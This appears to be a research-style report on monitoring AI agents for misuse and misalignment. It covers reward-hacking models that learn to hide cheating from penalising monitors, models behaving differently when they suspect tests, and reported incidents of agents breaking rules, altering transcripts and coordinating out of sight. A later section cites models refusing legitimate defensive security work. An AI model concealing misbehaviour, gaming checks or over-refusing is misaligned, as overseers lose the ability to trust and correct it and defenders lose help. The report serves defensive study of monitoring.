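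Developers can also investigate a model more thoroughly than detectives can investigate a thief, because only developers can repeat the same situation many times to see which warnings would have worked. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their re-creation of the GitHub attack 225 times on each of ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42% of the runs.

### Knowing that the plan is harmful

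Attackers know they are doing harm. They lie to the model, delete logs and disguise their tools, and monitors can look for these precautions. An agent may instead have concluded through motivated reasoning that its plan is harmless, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

A misaligned agent that believes its actions are acceptable has no reason to cover its tracks. This makes it easier to investigate afterwards, but it may be harder to notice at the time. Its transcript contains a confident, apparently sincere explanation of why everything is in order, and no signs of a cover-up that might make a monitor suspicious. Experience with attackers prepares defenders poorly for such an agent, because it teaches them to look for people who are hiding something.

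An agent that stops partway through an attack does not necessarily undo the harm or remove the traces. In the re-runs of the GitHub attack, models that did not continue usually left in place what they had already done to the maintainer, whereas a person who called off an attack after recognising the harm might be expected to undo it, or at least remove the traces.

Misaligned agents sometimes do have an attacker's motives. OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking the rules, expected a check and spent days preparing to get past it. Even without greed or fear of prison, an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to avoid any monitor it expects to stop it. The comparison with attackers fits best when an agent has an attractive way to cheat and believes that someone is checking, and it fits poorly when the agent thinks it has permission.

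### When training rewards hiding

Training can subject models to a pressure that attackers do not face. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In what researchers call reward hacking, the model earns the reward without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test that scores it. An obvious remedy is to withhold the reward when a monitor catches this. But cheating that the monitor misses still earns the reward, so training makes it more likely.

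Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to show when this remedy backfires. A successful task earns a reward of 1, honestly or not, and some tasks are impossible to do honestly. Cheating costs *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *p* and concealed cheating with a lower probability *q*. Once the developer withholds the reward from cheating that the monitor catches, the average payoffs are:

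- open cheating: 1 − *p* − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *q* − *c* − *k*

Concealed cheating is therefore better for the agent than open cheating whenever the penalty that hiding avoids, *p* − *q*, is greater than the burden of hiding, *c*. Whether it is also better than honest work depends on the task.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, *k* and *c* are both 0.05, and honest work takes 0.2 in effort.

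| What the agent does | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a task it can solve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, the agent does best by cheating openly on every task. Afterwards, it does best by working honestly on the tasks it can solve and concealing its cheating on the impossible ones. If one task in ten is impossible and the agent knows which, the monitor's alerts fall from 90 to three per 100 tasks, but the agent still cheats on ten. A developer who watched only the alerts would think the penalty had almost solved the problem.

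An agent that isn't sure which tasks are impossible may also cheat on some it could have solved. With these numbers, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever the agent thinks a task has more than a 25% chance of being impossible. To remove the incentive for concealed cheating on impossible tasks as well, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

This can happen even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, and the result ends up in every copy of the model. The nearest parallel in misuse is GTG-20006's loop, which kept rebuilding its malware until scanners missed it, although that loop changed only the malware, not Claude. Bans may remove careless attackers, but they can only favour attackers who are already careful. A penalty in training can produce evasive behaviour as well as favour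 it, as Hochberg explains, because training changes how the model behaves.

#### What the experiments found

Several experiments have produced the effect. In one that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested two kinds of monitor, a language model acting as a judge and a probe that checks the trained model's internal activity for signs of cheating. When either monitor triggered a penalty during training, the model consistently learned to cheat and evade the monitor. With the judge, it ended up only slightly better at the task than before training, and far worse than a model that had trained without cheating. With the probe,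 it ended up slightly worse than before training.

Simulated monitors with uncorrelated errors worked better than the real ones, despite being less accurate. A likely reason is that a model can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent blind spots but not its random errors. If so, a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work once it is used in training.

Other results are more reassuring. *hacktrace* (2026), which proposes a detector for reward hacking, cites a 2025 comparison in which a probe-based penalty nearly eliminated the behaviour. Hochberg reanalysed data from an earlier experiment that trained two fairly small models to write code, with penalties of different strengths from probes that look for deception. The models could earn a reward by passing a visible test, but other tests were hidden. The table gives the share of runs in which the model's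 pass rate on all the tests was more than 30 percentage points below its pass rate on the visible one, which the original researchers treated as a sign of deception.

| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Runs with stronger penalties had fewer large gaps, which we wouldn't expect if penalties always led models to hide their cheating. But a low probe score was unreliable for individual runs. Hochberg picked out 119 penalised runs that the probe rated as nearly free of deception, and 75 of them had gaps of more than 10 points. A gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating, because a model may simply have written code that works only for the visible test.

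The experiments show that penalties can teach models to evade a monitor, but not how often this happens when companies train their products. Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his model's payoff conditions apply to training language models. None of the experiments he compares with his model measured the costs and detection rates it depends on.

OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, to avoid teaching the model to hide from those monitors. But if the flagged behaviour earned a reward, training continues to reinforce it. OpenAI is also expanding the graders that score its models' work. If these graders lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, they will create the kind of penalty that Hochberg warns about. In Hochberg's model, an AI gains nothing from concealment if the developer removes the reward for all cheating, for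 instance by repairing the flaw that the cheating exploits, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

### Agents that suspect a test

Misuse cases don't show what models themselves are inclined to do. Tests are the obvious way to measure this, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

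A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and the 96% does not show that doing so changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. Anthropic's own audits come closer to showing an effect, because the share of audits that linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. But as cheema objected, the audits don't show the direction of the effect.

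It would be dangerous for a model to behave better when it suspects a test, because evaluations could then understate how often it misbehaves in real work. For example, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but misbehave in half of its opportunities when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real work, it will misbehave in 2% of opportunities in evaluations and 45% in real work. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on suspicion could also misbehave in 2% of opportunities in evaluations, but its rate in real work would be the same. An evaluator who sees only the 2% can't tell which of these models they are testing.

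Selection could produce such a model, much as it could produce concealed cheating. Hochberg describes an experiment by Ofria on digital organisms, which are self-copying programs. Ofria eliminated any that copied themselves faster than their parents had, and the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. A developer that releases only models that pass its tests might likewise select for models that recognise the tests and change their behaviour to pass.

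In AISI's work on the GitHub attack, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack, which suggests that the suspicion affected their behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such suspicion or better training explains the newer Claude models' improvement. Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the disagreement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as one. Being asked may have prompted some of those answers, or the model may have suspected a test without writing that down.

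Some models make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation. OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may be more reckless, so tests that look artificial can also exaggerate the danger. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether staged temptations reveal anything meaningful about a model.

Misuse cases have an advantage over tests because an extortionist seeking a ransom is trying to evade real defences, not performing for an evaluator. This advantage applies more to the attacker than to the agent, which may believe it is in an exercise because the attacker told it so. Real misuse therefore cannot replace the tests that evaluation awareness is making less reliable.

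### What carries over

Misuse cases can make misaligned agents look more or less dangerous than they are, depending largely on where the agent works. If it has wide access and nobody reads its transcripts, the cases probably understate what it could get away with. If it has little access and a monitor reads its reasoning, they probably overstate it. Either way, they don't show how often agents would try to hide something.

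| | What carries over from misuse | What does not | Effect of relying on misuse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Agents can rewrite tools, disguise work and keep trying after a failure | Attackers' agents have no need to plan without writing the plan down | Understates the danger |
| Inclination | Agents often follow instructions to evade a monitor | The operator supplies the wish to evade | Overstates the danger if readers treat directed evasion as a natural tendency |
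| Access | Methods that work once an attacker is inside a network | The break-in, which a trusted agent can skip | Understates the danger |
| Visibility | The limits of monitors that see only actions | The overseer can read the agent's reasoning | Overstates the danger, if someone reads it and the agent writes its plans down |
| After a catch | Trying again with a changed method | A fresh start under a new identity, since one catch casts suspicion on every copy | Overstates the danger, if the developer recognises the catch |
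| Awareness of harm | A false account of the work can mislead a monitor | Attackers know that they are doing harm and take precautions | Could go either way |
| Training | Monitors favour whatever they fail to catch | Penalties can change the model itself | Understates the danger, by an unknown amount |
| Suspicion of a test | Attackers' real stakes and real defences | The agent's behaviour when nobody directs it | Cannot correct the bias in tests |

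## What should monitoring take from these cases?

Misuse cases can teach us a lot about how monitoring fails, but little about how often agents will misbehave. Many of the failures had ordinary causes: a monitor looked at one account when the attack used dozens, a cover story worked, or staff closed an alert too early. Monitoring failed in similar ways in the incidents with no attacker, so most of the lessons apply to both misuse and misalignment.

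### Look at the whole operation

GTG-1002 split its espionage into small tasks and spread them over many accounts, so a monitor has to judge whole transcripts and linked accounts, not single steps. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this kind of attack. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
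2. The system groups requests with similar content, whichever account they came from.
3. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Few requests reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic hardly slows down. Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among benign conversations and compared their monitor with one that reads a single transcript at a time.

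| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single transcript | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single transcript | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouped | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helps, but Brown and colleagues found that its advantage shrinks when the volume of honest traffic becomes very large. A big AI developer probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each malicious one.

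*Magnet* (2026) tracks a single user across sessions and keeps a running total of the harmful capabilities the user has acquired. Honest sessions in between lower a user's violation rate but not this total. But the method assumes that attackers stay on one account, and GTG-1002 used more than one. A total that never falls might also make a busy, honest security company look more suspicious every month.

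The lesson holds for misalignment too. AISI's agents left accounts and instructions that later agents used, and OpenAI's agents planned together on a message board. A monitor that read one transcript at a time would have missed much of this. But the overseer has an easier job than the AI developer, because it already knows which agents are its own.

### Do not rely on stated intent

GTG-1002 claimed to be testing security, and the attacker in Mexico claimed to be hunting for bugs to report. Such framing can change whether a model complies. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models refused a request to collect stored passwords and delete the logs, but complied with a version that differed only in its introduction.

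Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by what the answer would do and ignoring its stated purpose. They consider how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could cause and how much expertise the answer supplies. They weigh these against how much the answer would help a defender and how often honest users make similar requests. They accept that judging requests one by one still misses an attack split into harmless-looking parts, so their method needs to be combined with monitoring of whole operations.

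Models that treat explanations as suspicious can harm honest people. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. The models date from 2024 and the rates are probably out of date, but a false claim of authorisation can still be worded the same way as a true one.

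Checking authorisation outside the conversation is safer. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals now handles riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. This would not stop everyone. Someone who steals a verified company's key may inherit its permissions. Anthropic also reports that one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

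With a misaligned agent, the misleading explanation may come from the agent itself, as when Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that its targets were simulated. But in another of Anthropic's incidents, the model's reasoning exposed the break-in. So monitors should judge an agent's actions both with and without its explanation.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) offers further evidence for concentrating on actions. It tests monitors on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for monitors that judged the content of the conversation.

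### Use monitors that see different things

AISI discovered the attack on GitHub by detecting Tor traffic through network monitoring, not by reading what the agents wrote. In the hotel attacks, a rebuilt file could get past a signature but still set off an alert through its behaviour. In both cases, a second kind of monitor could detect what the first had missed.

Combining different sources, such as transcripts, network traffic, account records and the model's internal activity, helps much more than adding a second monitor of the same kind, because two similar monitors may make the same mistakes. This holds for both misuse and misalignment, but in a misuse case usually no single organisation has all of these sources. The victim has the network traffic and the developer has the transcripts, so they have to share what they find.

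### A monitor that reads the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a probe can check for signs that a request is harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI.

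At each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam and condenses them to 64. It combines these with a memory of 128 numbers, which carries information forward from earlier in the conversation. The output is a harm score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *u* + *b*)

Here *u* is the updated memory, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alert when *p* passes a threshold. It has only about 350,000 adjustable values and reuses computation Beam has already done, so it needs much less computing power than a second language model.

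The probe was trained on about 52,000 conversations, most of them with agents. Roughly half came from real deployment, a third from an automated attacker, and the rest from outside vendors. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and used a fixed set of questions to label each chunk as harmful or harmless. If a user asked for something harmful and the model refused, the request was labelled harmful and the refusal harmless, so the probe could learn where in a conversation the harm was.

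Alfano and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe. The strict one allowed false alarms on at most 1% of the harmless conversations used for calibration, and the loose one allowed 5%. They then tested the probe on 6,282 new conversations and, separately, on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users.

| Result | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 80.2% | 94.1% |
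| Harmful chunks flagged | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless test conversations flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |

At the loose setting, the language model Kimi K3, used as a monitor, flagged 92.6% of the harmful conversations, almost as many as the probe, but only 72.7% of the harmful chunks. The probe's main advantage at this setting was therefore in locating the harm within a conversation. At the strict setting, the probe also flagged more of the harmful conversations (80.2%, against 64.9% for Kimi K3). Kimi K3 flagged fewer of the harmless coding sessions, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

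The probe's effect on Beam's speed depends on the hardware. With 64 simultaneous users and a dedicated chip for the probe, Beam's output fell by 0.6%. But this added a fifth chip to the four running Beam, so output per chip fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

#### Attacks unlike the training examples

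Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. At the loose setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of these successes, which would have cut Shade's success rate to 0.56%. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training conversations, so the attacks may have been somewhat similar to the training data.

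More importantly, Shade had attacked Beam without the probe, so it could not learn from the probe's alerts the way GTG-20006's agents learned from antivirus detections. The Shade result shows how the probe handles attacks designed to beat something else. An attacker who could see when the probe raised an alert would probably do better.

The probe did worse on single requests outside a conversation. At the loose setting, it flagged 78.7% of harmful requests and 5.7% of harmless ones. At low false-alarm rates, all three language models in the comparison did better than the probe.

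The probe's performance also depended on realistic training data. A probe trained only on the automated attacker's conversations scored 0.70 on conversations from real deployment and vendors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training on a similar amount of more varied data raised the score to 0.84. Even the full probe, at the strict setting, caught 92% of harmful conversations from the automated attacker but only 73% of those from deployment. Records of real misuse are therefore valuable for building monitors as well as for studying attackers.

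All these results concern misuse. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe would work on a model that is deliberately trying to evade it, especially if a developer also used its scores in training. There is reason for caution because, in experiments, models learned to evade probes that were used to penalise them. A good test would also have to account for models that recognise when they are being tested.

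### How many alerts are real?

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

In general, if a share *r* of sessions is malicious, and the monitor catches a share *c* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

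*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The table applies the formula to the probe, again with 100 malicious sessions in a million. It assumes the probe would catch the same share of them as it did in the test.

| Setting and source of the false-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, coding sessions | 80 | 900 | 8% |
| Loose, coding sessions | 94 | 5,600 | 1.7% |
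| Strict, harmless test conversations | 80 | 9,800 | 0.8% |
| Loose, harmless test conversations | 94 | 54,400 | 0.2% |

The harmless test conversations were meant to be challenging, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be closer to the rate for coding sessions. But the strict rate for coding sessions is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,700 per million.

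The monitor is useful even if only 8% of its alerts are real. One session in 10,000 is malicious, so a flagged session is about 800 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But if each alert takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing 1,090 alerts would take about 270 hours.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attackers. If the monitor in the first example caught every malicious session, 9% of its alerts would be real. If it instead made a tenth as many false alarms, 47% would be real. A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it reviews all the alerts, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alerts and 100 false ones, so 45% are real. If the second monitor makes the same mistakes as the first, it won't dismiss any of the false alarms, which is another reason to choose monitors that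 use different information.

False alarms are a bigger problem in monitoring for misalignment if concealed misbehaviour is rarer than misuse. If it occurred in one session in a million, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case it caught. However, one confirmed case gives the overseer reason to suspect every copy of the model, so the monitor doesn't need to catch every case.

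### Respond within hours

One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, according to Anthropic, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

A daily review of alerts has a one-in-eight chance of falling within a three-hour break-in. An hourly review would always fall within it and leave at least two hours to act. But the monitor also has to raise the alert early enough. Pramod and colleagues marked the period in each simulated attack between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. When attackers had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, monitors were good at detecting that something was wrong but poor at raising the first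 alert within this period.

At the loose setting, the probe first alerted before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful conversations, alerted later in 28%, and never alerted in 6%. A late alert could still interrupt a long intrusion, but it might not protect data the attacker has already copied.

People can't review every alert within minutes, and banning accounts automatically would mostly punish honest users. The first response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse, such as pausing the session or holding back one risky action until someone reviews it. Another option is to switch models. When a biology classifier raises an alert on Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology, so an honest user still gets some help.

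A fast response matters for misaligned agents too. AISI's agents acted without authorisation for about three days before anyone noticed. OpenAI staff received a warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue, and faster software would not have changed that decision. TechInformed reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

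### Treat a block as the start of an investigation

When a security product detected GTG-20006's malware, the group's agents rebuilt it. A defender who removed the file and closed the case would have been unprepared for the next version. After blocking malware, defenders should look for what the attacker can't change as easily, such as the servers, the stolen accounts and the malware's behaviour.

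AI developers can do the same after a refusal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for repeated requests that closely resemble ones the system has already denied. When Brown and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months, the attackers reused variants of the same attack under different accounts, so the monitor could connect attempts that an ordinary filter would treat as unrelated. Honest users also rephrase refused requests, so a repeat justifies a closer look but not a ban.

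After blocking an action by one of its own agents, the overseer should read what the agent did next, since Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again after a denial. An agent might also change its method much later. Scientific American reports that OpenAI revoked credentials when it deleted its agents' first message board, but agents later built another. They may not have been reacting to the deletion, but investigating the first board could still have prepared OpenAI for the second.

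### Keep records that the agent cannot alter

Some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts, so an overseer should keep a separate record of commands and results somewhere the agent has no permission to write. Any mismatch between this record and the transcript is reason enough to investigate.

In misuse cases, the attacker usually can't reach the developer's records but may be able to reach the victim's. The attacker in Mexico instructed Claude to delete logs, so organisations should copy their logs to a separate system as they are written. They also need to keep these logs long enough. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum European law sets for some AI logs may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

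### What stricter monitoring costs

#### Blocked defensive work

In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. Leading AI models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open models that it ran itself.

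Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on 430 security tasks. Seven were closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. Five of these refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open models rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Strict safeguards on closed models can therefore hinder defenders while attackers turn to open ones.

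Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so they also block some harmless requests close to the boundary. It widened this margin for Fable 5. In June 2026, SC Media quoted an IBM security researcher who complained that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

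Anthropic later said that Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Waxell, a software company, describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is not the same thing. Anthropic also changed its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so some interventions probably disappeared for that reason rather than because its classifiers became more accurate.

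#### Research that could help or harm

Better classifiers will not settle every case, because some research is useful to both defenders and attackers. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate, on a four-point scale, how far an answer to each request would take someone towards a working attack. Two experts gave the same rating only about half the time, though they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky in 82% of comparisons. A classifier that perfectly copied one expert would therefore still disagree with another about whether a request was safe or risky in about one case in six.

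These experts judged only what an answer would make possible. Intent is even harder to judge, because people with different plans can write the same text. The user may also have no bad intent. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm, and Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program.

For such work, a developer can ask who the person is, which institution supervises the work and what the results would enable. It can then give the most dangerous help only to people it has checked. This will exclude some honest researchers who lack a suitable institution, and it won't stop a checked researcher from misusing the results.

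#### Privacy

To link accounts, a monitor has to compare conversations from unrelated users. In the example of a million sessions, human reviewers would also read parts of about 1,000 honest ones, which might contain medical questions, business plans or unpublished research. Keeping the records for a long time adds to the privacy risk, because they could leak or a government could demand them.

A developer can reduce the intrusion on privacy by having software do the first review, showing human reviewers only the relevant passages, and deleting unflagged records sooner. But deleting records sooner makes it harder to investigate attacks discovered months later. A company that monitors its own agents sees fewer outsiders' conversations, but the transcripts may still contain customers' data.

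### What should incident reports record?

Even the best reports often leave out who decided to adapt. Anthropic's leave unclear who noticed the failures of GTG-2002's tools and how far a person was involved in GTG-20006's rebuilds. A useful report would give the following details for each block that led to a change:

- what the monitor blocked, and when
- who learned of the block, and how
- who decided to respond, and whether an earlier instruction had already required it
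- who chose and carried out the new method
- from whom the change was meant to hide the activity, and whether it worked

For example, a report might state that an antivirus program blocked a file at 14:05 and that the agent read the alert a minute later. It might add that the operator had left a standing instruction to rebuild any blocked file, that the agent chose the changes, and that the new version passed at 14:20, hours before the operator next logged in. A reader could tell from this that a person had decided in advance to evade detection and that the agent had worked out how.

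Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording two kinds of autonomy: how much the designers intended the agent to have, and how much it actually had during the incident. For example, an agent might be designed to need approval for every step, but its user might approve everything without reading it. They also want reports to identify who or what started each action and whose permissions the agent was using. Estimating how common such behaviour is would also require the number of tasks monitored and the monitor's detection rate.

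Reports should cover failed attempts too. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on harm. An attack like the one on GitHub, which a maintainer stopped before it did any known damage, would not trigger it. AI developers could copy aviation's system, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Authorities remove identifying details, and people are not punished for reporting mistakes.

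Only investigators should receive the detailed logs. For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using broad categories instead of narrative text, because categories reveal less about the people involved. A report could put the decision to adapt in one of five categories: a person decided beforehand, a person decided after the block, the agent decided while serving a malicious goal, the agent decided with no malicious person involved, or the records do not show who decided.
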